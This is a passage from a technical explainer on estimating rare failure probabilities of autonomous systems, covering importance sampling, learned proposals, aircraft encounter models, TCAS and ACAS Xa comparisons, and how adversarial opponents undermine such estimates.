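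Innes and Ramamoorthy considered the version with Markov chains, which they call multilevel splitting. They accepted that it handles long sequences better than their own approach, but judged it too slow for simulators that take significant time per run, because every change to a scenario requires another simulation.

### Changing disturbances only when it matters

A proposal can also depend on the situation, so that it changes probabilities only where needed. In the example with three critical frames, testers can raise the miss rate to 50% in those three and leave the other 97 unchanged. An eighth of the runs still crash, but every crash now has the same weight, 0.02³ or 8 in a million. About 700 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

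In general, let V(s) be the chance of eventual failure from state s. If a disturbance x leads from s to s′, the ideal *state-dependent proposal* is

q*(x | s) = p(x | s) × V(s′) / V(s)

The ideal proposal for a multi-step scenario makes a disturbance more likely in proportion to how much it raises the probability of failure. The likelihood ratio at each step is V(s)/V(s′), where V(s) is the probability of failure from the state before the disturbance and V(s′) is the probability from the state after it. Multiplying these ratios along a run cancels every intermediate term, leaving the probability of failure at the start divided by the probability at the end. The probability at the end of a failing run is 1, so every failing run from the same starting state has the same weight, however long the scenario. As with the earlier ideal proposal, testers would need to know the failure probability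 already, so they have to learn an approximation.

Innes and Ramamoorthy used the cross-entropy method, with ten rounds of 100 runs, to train a small neural network that chooses the detection rate from the distance between the two cars alone. The weights varied so much that the least likely runs had practically no influence on the fit, so they raised each weight to the power 0.1 during training and used the true weights only for the final estimate. The resulting proposal left the detector almost unchanged at safe distances and made it miss more often as the cars got close.

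In the last 100 runs, 52 crashed. The estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ with a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to check by plain simulation. It also depends on the assumption that, for a given scene, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. A real detector may miss an unusual vehicle in every frame, which would make crashes far more common.

### Tests against known failure rates

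In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), Corso, Kim and colleagues extended the cross-entropy method to state-dependent proposals and tested it on a problem where they could check the answer. A controller balances an upright pendulum for 20 steps while random torques push it. The pendulum falls, to the left or right, in about two of every 100,000 runs. They used techniques from reinforcement learning to train neural networks that choose the torque distribution at each step, and gave each method 50,000 runs in each of ten trials.

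A single network usually learned to make the pendulum fall in only one direction. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of just 2 percentage points across trials. With two networks, each specialising in one direction, the average absolute error fell to 10%. A second algorithm, which learned V(s) and derived the proposal from it, had errors of at least 30%. Both algorithms failed in early experiments with many disturbances per step.

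The method that Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer published in December 2024 keeps a set of runs and draws a new candidate for each place in the set. The candidate replaces the old run with probability min(1, w_new/w_old), where the weights also give partial credit to near failures. The network then trains on the whole set, counting every run equally. A run with an enormous weight can remain in its place, but it cannot dominate the training as it could in a weighted fit.

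They compared four methods on four systems, again with ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the true failure probability:

| System | Steps × disturbances per step | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 2022 reinforcement-learning method | December 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 × 1 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
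| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 × 5 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 × 1 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 × 6 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The F-16 result is the most impressive because each scenario contains 1,200 random numbers. The network learned to corrupt the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. Plain simulation would need about 1.5 million runs to reach a relative error of 10%, roughly thirty times as many as the new proposal needs, including its training runs. In the aircraft encounters, the cross-entropy proposal favoured intruders approaching from below, while the new proposal covered approaches from both above and below.

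These are strong results for failure probabilities of a few in 100,000, which are high enough to check with plain simulation. Delecki and colleagues estimated their reference values from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs would produce about 200 failures, giving the reference value an uncertainty of 7%, so the reported error of 6% may come largely from the reference value. Nobody can make the same check for a failure probability of one in a billion on a simulator this slow.

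Researchers have since applied the approach to software agents built on language models, where each step is a token (a word or part of a word) and the weight is a product of token probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) used an altered copy of the model as the proposal and estimated events as rare as one in a billion. In one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling.

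### Learning only from dangerous moments

In ordinary traffic, most moments involve no danger, whatever the other drivers do next. This makes it hard to train a network on whole journeys, because its choices affect the outcome at very few steps. Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this with *dense reinforcement learning*. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), they trained the networks that choose manoeuvres only on safety-critical data. They removed the uncritical moments from each recorded sequence and joined the critical ones together.

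The trained networks control the vehicles around the car under test. These vehicles drive normally until a critical moment, when one may, for example, cut in with a higher probability than in real traffic. At all other steps the proposal equals the base distribution, so the ratio is 1 and adds no variation. If only 10 of the 200 steps in the first example needed a shift, the effective sample size of 10,000 runs would be about 6,700 instead of three.

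Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a motorway track and an urban track. Augmented reality added simulated vehicles to the physical road, so the car could have dangerous encounters without other real vehicles. They reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than evaluating the car through ordinary driving.

This speed-up applies only to failures that begin in moments the testers recognise as critical. For example, the car might brake sharply for a shadow on an empty road. No nearby vehicle has made a risky manoeuvre, so the accelerated test produces this failure no more often than ordinary driving does.

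*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds on this work. It proposes a two-part safety assessment, and both parts use the same design as the earlier work, with a model of natural traffic and a second distribution that has more safety-critical events.

### NASA's search followed by weighting

In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), Lipkis and Agogino of NASA's Ames Research Center use adaptive stress testing as the first stage of a probability estimate. They train an agent with a stress-testing reward from many different starting states. The result is a *failure policy*, a neural network that gives, for any state, the disturbance on the most likely path to failure.

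At each step of the second stage, testers draw a disturbance from the base distribution. They use it unchanged with a probability of 5% and otherwise add the failure policy's suggestion to it. They then weight the runs as usual. Lipkis and Agogino later called the method *reinforcement-learning-informed sampling*.

The 5% share is a defensive mixture, which in earlier examples kept every weight below a fixed limit. Here it limits each step's ratio to 20, but the product over ten steps can reach 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Testers could restore the limit of 20 for the whole run by making one random choice at the start, with a 5% chance of using the base distribution for every step.

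Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on an aircraft that approaches a runway in gusty wind and takes no corrective action. It starts slightly off the centreline, drifts sideways at random for ten steps, and fails if it lands too far from the centreline. The problem is simple enough to calculate the failure probability exactly, and it is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, they estimated 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need roughly 20 trillion runs for similar precision.

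Much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from the starting position, which the method draws from the base distribution without a shift. In this problem, about half of the failure probability comes from approaches that start more than 5.3 standard deviations off the centreline, and only about one of the 10 million runs would start that far out. Shifting the starting position as well should give a much better estimate.

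Lipkis and Agogino listed several weaknesses of their method, including that the estimate is consistently too low if the agent has not finished learning and tends to be less accurate in scenarios with many steps. They also tried the search stage on collision avoidance software for small drones. In slides from May 2023, they reported that the failure policy caused a near mid-air collision in 97% of runs, but they gave no failure probability for that system.

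Their next version, published in May 2025, abandoned importance sampling because its variance could become unacceptably high. In Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, the failures that the agent finds are the starting points for Markov chains. To get a probability, the method moves gradually from all scenarios to failing ones. Let d be how far a run stayed from failure, with d = 0 for a failure, and multiply the base density by e^(−λd). At λ = 0 this is the base distribution, and as λ grows, only failures remain. Their formula is equivalent to

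ln P_fail = −∫ E_λ[d] dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity

where E_λ[d] is the average distance from failure at a given λ. Markov chains supply these averages. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the probability, the estimate can never be negative, and the margin of error is a factor instead of a fixed amount.

The formula was tested on a drone that drifts up and down at random for five steps, with its control system already out of action. The true probability of dropping more than 15 metres is 9.9 × 10⁻¹². The search took 100,000 runs and the estimate another 10 million. The estimate was 13% too low, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² to 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. In 1,000 repetitions, the estimated logarithms were on average 0.7 standard errors too high. The test shows that the formula works but not that it is efficient. Someone who knew how this drone fails could shift all five disturbances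 equally and get a relative error of 10% from about 770 runs.

A second test used a drone whose controller tries to keep it in place, but a sign error in the software stopped it from correcting drift along the diagonals. The search needed about 10,000 runs to learn how to exploit this error. The Markov chains then generated a large set of failures, while 10 million plain runs produced none. Lipkis and Agogino did not report a failure probability for this drone. In both tests where they compared an estimate with the exact probability, the vehicle was drifting without effective control.

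They also describe the approach as fairly tolerant of errors in the disturbance model. The agent uses probabilities only to rank failures, so it can still find a fault if the assumed gusts are somewhat too weak, whereas plain simulation might never reach it. Testers can then rerun the Markov chains with corrected gusts without retraining the agent. The claim is reasonable for finding failures, but not for estimating their probability. For the drifting drone, gusts 10% stronger raise the true failure probability about 55-fold.

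### A cheaper stand-in for the simulator

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, testers can train a *surrogate model* to predict which scenarios fail and calculate the failure probability from its predictions. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, did this for a neural network that detects runways in camera images during landing. They described each approach by two numbers, the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and generated the image with a flight simulator. They counted a failure when the network did not detect the runway.

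Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at every point and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. In each round they picked three new approaches to simulate:

- one where the surrogate was most uncertain, with a preference for likely approaches;
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure;
- one from the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to its base probability.

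After 333 rounds they had simulated 999 approaches, of which 571 failed. They then divided the range of distances and angles into a grid of 500 by 500 points and added up the base probabilities of all the points where the surrogate predicted a failure. This gave a failure probability of 0.58%, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 simulations. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs and would need about 17,000 runs for a relative error of 10%.

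On three artificial problems with known answers, the same method had errors below 1%. No true value was available to check the 0.58% estimate for the runway detector, and its accuracy depends on whether the surrogate has found every important failure region. A finer grid would not reveal a region the surrogate had missed. The estimate also leaves out conditions that could affect the image, such as weather, time of day and choice of runway. According to Moss and colleagues, the method was being used to supplement the certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

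The grid makes this approach unsuitable for scenarios with many inputs. Even with ten points per input, ten inputs would require 10 billion grid points, and the F-16 scenario has 1,200 inputs. Moss and colleagues also tested an agent that makes a long series of decisions from noisy observations, but their surrogate used only the agent's starting position, and the simulator generated the later randomness. About 9% of their runs failed, for a failure with a probability of about 0.04%. Using only the starting position works if it largely determines the danger, but helps much less if a failure requires an unlucky sequence of events later on.

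Engineers in industry also have trouble with high dimensions. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, May 2026) reports the views of 21 practitioners at one large car company on 17 research papers about testing driving systems. One of the papers combined subset simulation with Markov chains to estimate a failure probability in car-following. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but the high-dimensional space of scenarios was a key limitation. Even simple cases need many parameters, and it was unclear to the practitioners which ones the published studies included and how the methods performed as the number grew.

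The review covers a single company and does not report how many dimensions the company's engineers can handle. It identifies another obstacle, which is that many of the company's scenarios are recordings that the engineers cannot yet freely search or modify. Subset simulation, splitting and state-dependent proposals all require a simulator in which testers can change what happens at each step.

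## How much does the estimate depend on the assumed behaviour of the surroundings?

Importance sampling gives an estimate that is unbiased only for the base distribution the testers have stated. If that distribution makes other drivers more patient than they really are, the method estimates the failure probability among patient drivers, and further runs make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that a failure probability is "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated. Errors in the simulator's physics, such as the grip of the tyres, would remain even if the base distribution were perfect.

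### A 20% error in the spread

Take again the system that fails when a normally distributed disturbance exceeds 4. Suppose the testers assume a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 1.2. The true failure probability is then about 13.5 times what they calculate, and the discrepancy is larger for rarer failures:

| Failure threshold | Failure probability, standard deviation 1 | Failure probability, standard deviation 1.2 | Ratio |
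|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 6.21 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.5 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 54 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 290 |

With a threshold of 4, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure probability by about 17%. To keep the resulting error to 10%, testers need to know the standard deviation to within 0.6%, which takes about 14,000 independent recordings of the disturbance. With a good proposal, 450 simulator runs are enough for the same precision, so collecting the recordings can easily become harder than running the simulations.

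The 14,000 recordings are enough only if the disturbance is normally distributed. Suppose that 99% of disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1%, perhaps from a loose connector, have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is only 1.04, but the failure probability is 30 times as high. A thousand recordings would have a 39% chance of containing no disturbance above 4.

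### Close encounters on radar

Aviation engineers call their base distributions *encounter models*. Such a model simulates how two aircraft would fly without a collision avoidance system in the last minute or so before they pass each other. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the model that supplied the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters in the stress-testing search on ACAS X.

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, started with nine months of records from more than 120 American radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. A coarse filter picked out 5,156,995 possible encounters. They reduced these to 411,867 by removing poor tracks, pairs in which both aircraft were flying without air traffic control, formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and flights in special-use airspace.

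They described each encounter by 16 variables and counted how often different values occurred together. An algorithm used the data to choose which variables should depend on which others. Generating a new encounter takes five steps:

1. Draw an altitude layer, then a class of airspace from the table for that layer. In the lowest layer, for example, the chance of Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, is 11%.
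2. Draw the type of each aircraft and its initial speed, acceleration, climb rate and turn rate, using tables that depend on the earlier draws.
3. Draw how closely the aircraft will pass and at what angle.
4. Update the climb and turn rates every second, using a second set of tables.
5. Shift and rotate the two flight paths so that the aircraft pass at the chosen distance and angle.

Testers simulate these encounters with and without the collision avoidance system to estimate the probability of failure per encounter. They then multiply that probability by the encounter rate, about 0.02 per flight hour. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in a near mid-air collision, there are about two near mid-air collisions per million flight hours.

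Failures tend to come from rare situations, where the counts are less reliable than for common ones. The model sorts climb rates into ranges and treats every value within a range as equally likely. The top range runs from 3,000 to 5,000 feet per minute, and the initial draw never produces anything higher. In one of the ACAS X failures that stress testing found, both aircraft were climbing or descending at more than 4,200 feet per minute. How often the model produces such an encounter depends on the assumption that all rates in the top range are equally likely.

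Kochenderfer and colleagues also added one to every count, so that no combination has a probability of zero. Among 28,204 encounters between 10,000 and 18,000 feet, none took place in Class D airspace, and the model gives that combination a probability of 1 in 28,208. Importance sampling requires such combinations to remain possible, but this probability comes from a statistical convention, not radar data.

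Kochenderfer and colleagues validated the model by comparing 10,000 generated encounters with the recorded ones on features they had not built in. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 11.4% of generated encounters and 12.5% of recorded ones. Slow-closing encounters, which are known to make TCAS less effective, made up 0.56% of the generated set and 0.34% of the recorded one. They considered this realistic, which seems fair for crossings, but the model produced slow-closing encounters about 65% too often, more than chance would explain.

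Earlier encounter models were much cruder. The first American one, from 1984, used 1,683 encounters and included only vertical motion, according to *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). Its successors allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension, whereas real aircraft often made several. Collision avoidance systems take time to register a manoeuvre, so the older models probably left out some of the hardest cases.

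A model also describes a particular population of aircraft. The radar records contained few, if any, unmanned aircraft, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warned against applying the model to them without adjustment. The laboratory has since added models for unmanned aircraft and low-altitude traffic, according to *em overview*, a guide to the model family. Most gliders and balloons carry no transponder, so *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) models them from satellite navigation tracks. These tracks show how gliders fly but not how often airliners meet them, so testers can estimate the probability of failure per encounter but not the number of failures per flight hour.

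### Drivers learned from video

The driver models that O'Kelly and colleagues trained on motorway recordings serve the same purpose, but they are harder to inspect. An encounter model lists its probabilities in tables, whereas a driver model encodes them across the weights of a neural network. The simulated drivers also react to the car under test throughout the scenario, so they have to behave plausibly in situations that the recordings do not contain, including most dangerous ones.

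O'Kelly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks of this type matched recorded drivers on speeds, lane changes, hard braking and collision rates. That is good evidence about how people drive around other human drivers. But the recordings contain no self-driving cars, so they can't show whether people follow one more closely or cut in front of it more often.

### Three sets of encounters

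Lincoln Laboratory tested the same version of ACAS Xa, the form of ACAS X that directly replaces TCAS, on several sets of encounters. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | TCAS near mid-air collision probability | ACAS Xa near mid-air collision probability | Reduction with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
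| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 54% |

The failure probability of ACAS Xa is 107 times higher on the SA01 set than on the LLCEM set. Most of this gap is intentional. LLCEM is Lincoln Laboratory's radar-based model, while the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, describes SA01 as a specialised safety model for encounters like the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. SA01 is also the name of a known weakness in TCAS, which MITRE, an American research organisation, describes as a late or missing reversal of an instruction when a reversal could have prevented a near mid-air collision. At Überlingen, a Tupolev and a Boeing 757 collided while both were descending, after the Tupolev's crew did not follow an instruction to climb. FlightGlobal explains that two aircraft descending together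 can stay at the same altitude and prevent TCAS from reversing its instructions.

The SA01 figure is therefore a failure probability for a deliberately difficult kind of encounter. Its effect on the overall failure probability depends on how common such encounters are. If they replaced 1% of the LLCEM set, the overall failure probability of ACAS Xa would roughly double, to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The two larger sets also differ by a factor of two. SAVAL probably comes from AVAL, which the SESAR Joint Undertaking calls a general safety model. European safety models typically include only aircraft that pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally, so part of this difference may be intentional too.

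Comparisons between the two systems are much more stable. ACAS Xa had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS across the three sets. Both systems face the same encounters, so a base distribution that is too easy or too hard affects both results, and the error partly cancels out of the ratio. The evidence that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular collision rate.

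### Altimeter errors and disobedient pilots

The base distribution also covers the instruments and pilots. Testers usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then calculate the chance that altimeter errors would have turned the resulting miss into a near mid-air collision. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), tested this method. Stroeve put the errors into the simulation, so that they could affect the collision avoidance system's instructions, and ran each encounter 20 times.

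The encounters all led to a near mid-air collision if nobody intervened, and there were 50,000 of each type. A later paper, Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, summarises how much higher the failure probability was than the conventional estimate:

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
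| Changes in climb or descent only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The 63% comes from only about 50 near mid-air collisions in a million runs, so its exact size is uncertain. The increases occur because a small altimeter error can change the instruction a pilot receives. In one encounter with TCAS, where only one pilot obeyed, the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in another. Adding a small error to the final distance of 1,380 feet would not have predicted the second outcome.

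The increases are larger for ACAS Xa, and Stroeve suggests this may be because its developers repeatedly adjusted the software in response to simulations that handled altimeter errors in the conventional way. This is a conjecture, but the same problem could arise in other systems. If developers and certifiers use the same base distribution, the software may perform well partly because it fits that distribution's mistakes. Stroeve therefore recommends that certifiers use different models from those the developers used.

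Pilot behaviour had a much larger effect. When every pilot obeyed after the standard delay, between 0 and 3.9 of every 1,000 encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, depending on the system and the type of encounter. Stroeve then let each pilot ignore the first instruction with a probability of 10%, and also varied how quickly and strongly pilots responded. The range rose to between 10 and 21 per 1,000 if pilots who ignored the first instruction also ignored later ones, and to between 1.2 and 9.5 if they could change their minds. These changes were far larger than the differences between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

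Nobody knows the true chance that a pilot ignores every instruction, which is assumed here to be 10%. Stroeve cites a pilot survey that suggests about 11% of instructions are not followed, and American radar data in which pilots followed only 62% of initial instructions to climb or descend. The collision avoidance system can do nothing when both pilots ignore every instruction. If they decide independently, this happens in 1% of encounters when each pilot has a 10% chance of doing so, and in 14% when each has a 38% chance.

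### Reweighting stored runs

When testers learn that a base distribution was wrong, they don't always need to repeat the simulations. If they stored each scenario x_i and its proposal density q(x_i), they can replace the old base density with the corrected one, p_new:

P_fail,new ≈ (1/N) Σ 1{f(x_i) violates ψ} p_new(x_i) / q(x_i)

When the assumed distribution changes, the outcomes of the stored runs stay the same and only their weights change. Suppose the testers in the example with a threshold of 4 have stored 450 runs from the proposal centred on 4. Reweighting them to a standard deviation of 1.2 gives the new failure probability with a relative error of about 8%. If the testers don't know the true standard deviation, they can use the same runs to calculate a range. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for a standard deviation of 1, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for 1.1 and 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ for 1.2. A regulator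 would learn more from this range than from a single number with a narrow error bar.

This works only if the old proposal sampled the scenarios that matter under the corrected distribution. In the example, the average squared weight is infinite if the new standard deviation exceeds 1.41, because the stored runs then contain too few extreme disturbances.

Long scenarios are harder to reweight. Suppose testers have 10,000 plain runs, each with 200 independent, normally distributed disturbances, and discover that they set the standard deviation of every disturbance too low. Reweighting the runs to raise it by 5% leaves the equivalent of about 3,500 equally weighted runs, and raising it by 10% leaves about 110. If it has to rise by 20%, the weights vary so much that the runs are useless, and the testers have to simulate again.

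### Noise at its specified maximum

Another way to handle uncertainty is to set each disturbance at the worst level a specification allows. Stroeve took most sensor errors from the performance standards for collision avoidance systems. The trucking study also treated its assumed perception noise as a maximum, on the grounds that smaller errors cannot make the truck less safe.

That argument holds only if more noise always makes failure more likely. It does in the threshold example, but a collision requires two vehicles to be in the same place, and noise can move them apart. If the altimeters of two aircraft show the same altitude and their errors are at the limit of the standard, the chance that the aircraft are actually within 100 feet of each other vertically is 88% at sea level but 54% at 40,000 feet, where the standard permits larger errors.

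Stroeve found a similar effect in full simulations. In encounters with turns, ACAS Xa had fewer near mid-air collisions when distance and bearing errors were added to the altimeter errors. For encounters with turns alone, the counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but in some individual runs these errors prevented a collision by changing the instructions.

A pilot who responds slowly to a collision avoidance system can be more dangerous than one who ignores it. In one of Stroeve's simulated encounters with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored the system. When that pilot obeyed slowly instead, the instructions reversed just as the pilot began to respond, leading to a near mid-air collision.

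Testers can check whether a maximum noise level gives a conservative estimate by repeating the estimate at several lower levels. If the failure probability ever falls as the noise rises, they should report the highest probability they found, not the one at the maximum noise level. As with the truck's sensors, they also need to vary whether errors persist over time.

### Comparison with accidents in service

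The most direct check would be to compare an estimate with the accident rate after the system enters service. No one appears to have published such a comparison for a rare-event estimate of the kind described here.

The closest example is a revised estimate of collision risk for version 7.0 of TCAS. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, cites an earlier estimate that SA01 and a second weakness together caused a collision risk of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or one collision every three years in European airspace. That estimate was based on how often such events had occurred up to 2005. EUROCONTROL examined British and French recordings from 2009, covering 3.4 million flight hours, and found two events of each kind. It used these data to lower the estimate to 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one collision every 7.5 years. This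 was still about ten times the tolerable rate, so EUROCONTROL continued to call for a rapid move to version 7.1.

This update corrected the estimate of how often dangerous events occur, which is an input to the calculation. It did not test whether the predicted number of collisions was right. Even the corrected input is uncertain, because a count of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average between 1.1 and 10.2.

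It would take many years of accident records to settle the question. If the true rate is one collision every 7.5 years, there is a 26% chance of seeing none in ten years, and the software may well change in the meantime.

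## What changes when an opponent chooses the scenario?

A driver who cuts in too closely isn't trying to make the autonomous car crash. If testers misjudge how often drivers do this, better data will correct the mistake. An armed opponent wants the system to fail and can study it before deciding what to do.

Testers can separate what an opponent chooses from what happens by chance by dividing scenarios according to *tactic*, a course of action that the opponent can choose, such as approaching at low altitude. The failure probability is then a sum over tactics:

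P_fail = Σ P(tactic k) × P(failure | tactic k)

Here P(tactic k) is the share of engagements in which the opponent uses tactic k. The other term, the *conditional failure probability*, is the chance of failure given that tactic. It still depends on disturbances that nobody controls, such as sensor noise, so importance sampling can estimate it in the usual way.

In traffic, how often close cut-ins happen depends on the habits of millions of drivers who know nothing about the car's software. If an update made the car worse at handling them, drivers would not start cutting in more often. But an opponent who learns that the system handles a tactic badly will use that tactic more often.

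### One engagement in 10,000

Suppose an autonomous weapon defends a ship against incoming missiles. It fails in half of the engagements in which the attacker uses tactic A, and in one in a million of those with tactic B. In past engagements, attackers used A once in 10,000 times and B otherwise. A base distribution built from these records gives

P_fail = 0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

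That is about one failure in 20,000 engagements. If an opponent learns about A and always uses it, the failure probability rises to 0.5, nearly 10,000 times higher.

More simulation cannot reveal this. A billion plain runs would give 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 0.4%, and a good proposal would give the same estimate with far fewer runs. If the testers use tactic A in half of their runs, about a quarter of all runs fail. But each failure with A then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which brings the estimate back to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The weights restore A's historical share, which the opponent will change.

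Testers can reuse the stored runs to try other shares. If the opponent uses A in a fraction a of engagements, the failure probability is 0.5a + 0.000001(1 − a). This ranges from one in a million to one half, and testers cannot determine a from the simulator.

Reweighting fails completely for a tactic C that no attacker has used before. If the base distribution gives C zero probability, a proposal can omit C and still produce an unbiased estimate, but only for a world in which nobody uses C. When the testers later learn about C, they have no stored runs of it to reweight, and the formula would divide by a proposal density of zero, so they have to run new simulations. A defensive mixture would not have prevented this, because the base distribution it draws from doesn't contain C either.

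Comparisons between two systems also become less reliable. ACAS Xa did better than TCAS on every set of encounters, but such a ranking can reverse when an opponent chooses the scenario. Suppose a software update lowers the weapon's failure probability against A from 0.5 to 0.1 but raises it against B from one in a million to one in 10,000. If A and B occur in their historical shares, the update doubles the overall failure probability, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the opponent always uses the more effective tactic, the update reduces the failure probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

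### Intruders who choose at random

Importance sampling can technically be applied to simulated attackers as long as somebody specifies how they choose their actions. Krall, Kuhl and Yang (2020), in *Estimation of cyber network risk using rare event simulation*, estimated how often an intruder would reach the main data stores of an imaginary healthcare provider. The intruder gets ten attempts. For each one, the simulator picks a machine at random from those within reach, then one of the services running on it, with probabilities that depend on how much each service is assumed to interest an attacker. The attempt then succeeds or fails at random, with success rates derived from a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

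The proposal multiplies every success rate by up to two, and the importance weights correct for this. In one set of experiments, where the intruder always moved on from the machine it had captured most recently, doubling the success rates reduced the number of runs needed by about 83.5%, or a factor of six.

In another set, the intruder could attack from any captured machine. Krall and colleagues used 4 million runs for this strategy and 50,000 for the other, because the first needed far more runs for a good estimate. The difference suggests that an intruder who spreads out is much less likely to reach the best-protected data within ten attempts. A real intruder who realised this would choose the more effective strategy, just as the missile attacker would choose tactic A.

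Even within each strategy, the simulated intruder ignores useful information. On the machine with the most valuable data, it is about equally likely to attack the file-sharing service and the database, even though the study's scoring gives these attacks success rates of about 23% and 13%, respectively. The intruder's random movement probably matters more than its choice of service. If an intruder has three machines to choose from at each of four steps, choosing at random gives the direct route only once in 81 times, whereas an intruder with a map of the network can take it every time. The estimates are therefore conditional failure probabilities for intruders who move randomly in a specified way. They can help an engineer compare network layouts against such intruders, but they may greatly understate the risk from a well-informed one.

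### The dispute over bioterrorism

The most detailed argument about modelling an opponent's choices as chance concerns bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents. A DHS contractor adapted a method engineers had developed for nuclear power plant accidents. The method uses an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at each uncertain event. In this assessment, the tree ran from the decision to attack to the number of deaths. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, including the attackers' choice of target and agent. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that scenario, and multiplying that by the number of deaths gives the scenario's contribution to the risk.

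DHS asked the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, to review the method. The Council's 2008 report, *A Call for Change*, concluded that for decisions this complex, the chance of each move an attacker might make "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The Council reasoned that experts base their probabilities on past events, while terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to exploit weaknesses in the defences. It recommended that DHS not base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults.

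In the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the Council described three ways to calculate the attackers' choices:

- A decision tree keeps the chance events but replaces each probability for an attacker's choice with the option that maximises expected damage.
- An optimisation model has three stages. The defender invests in protection, the attacker observes this and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has bought.
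- A game-theoretic model calculates both sides' choices together and allows the consequences to vary at random.

All three take the attacker's goals, resources and technical limits as inputs. In the weapon example, the inputs would be the two conditional failure probabilities and the assumption that the attacker wants the weapon to fail. The output would be that the attacker uses A.

In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the Council's committee argued the case by imagining the DHS method applied to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned a small probability to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and another to their choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying the deaths by both probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

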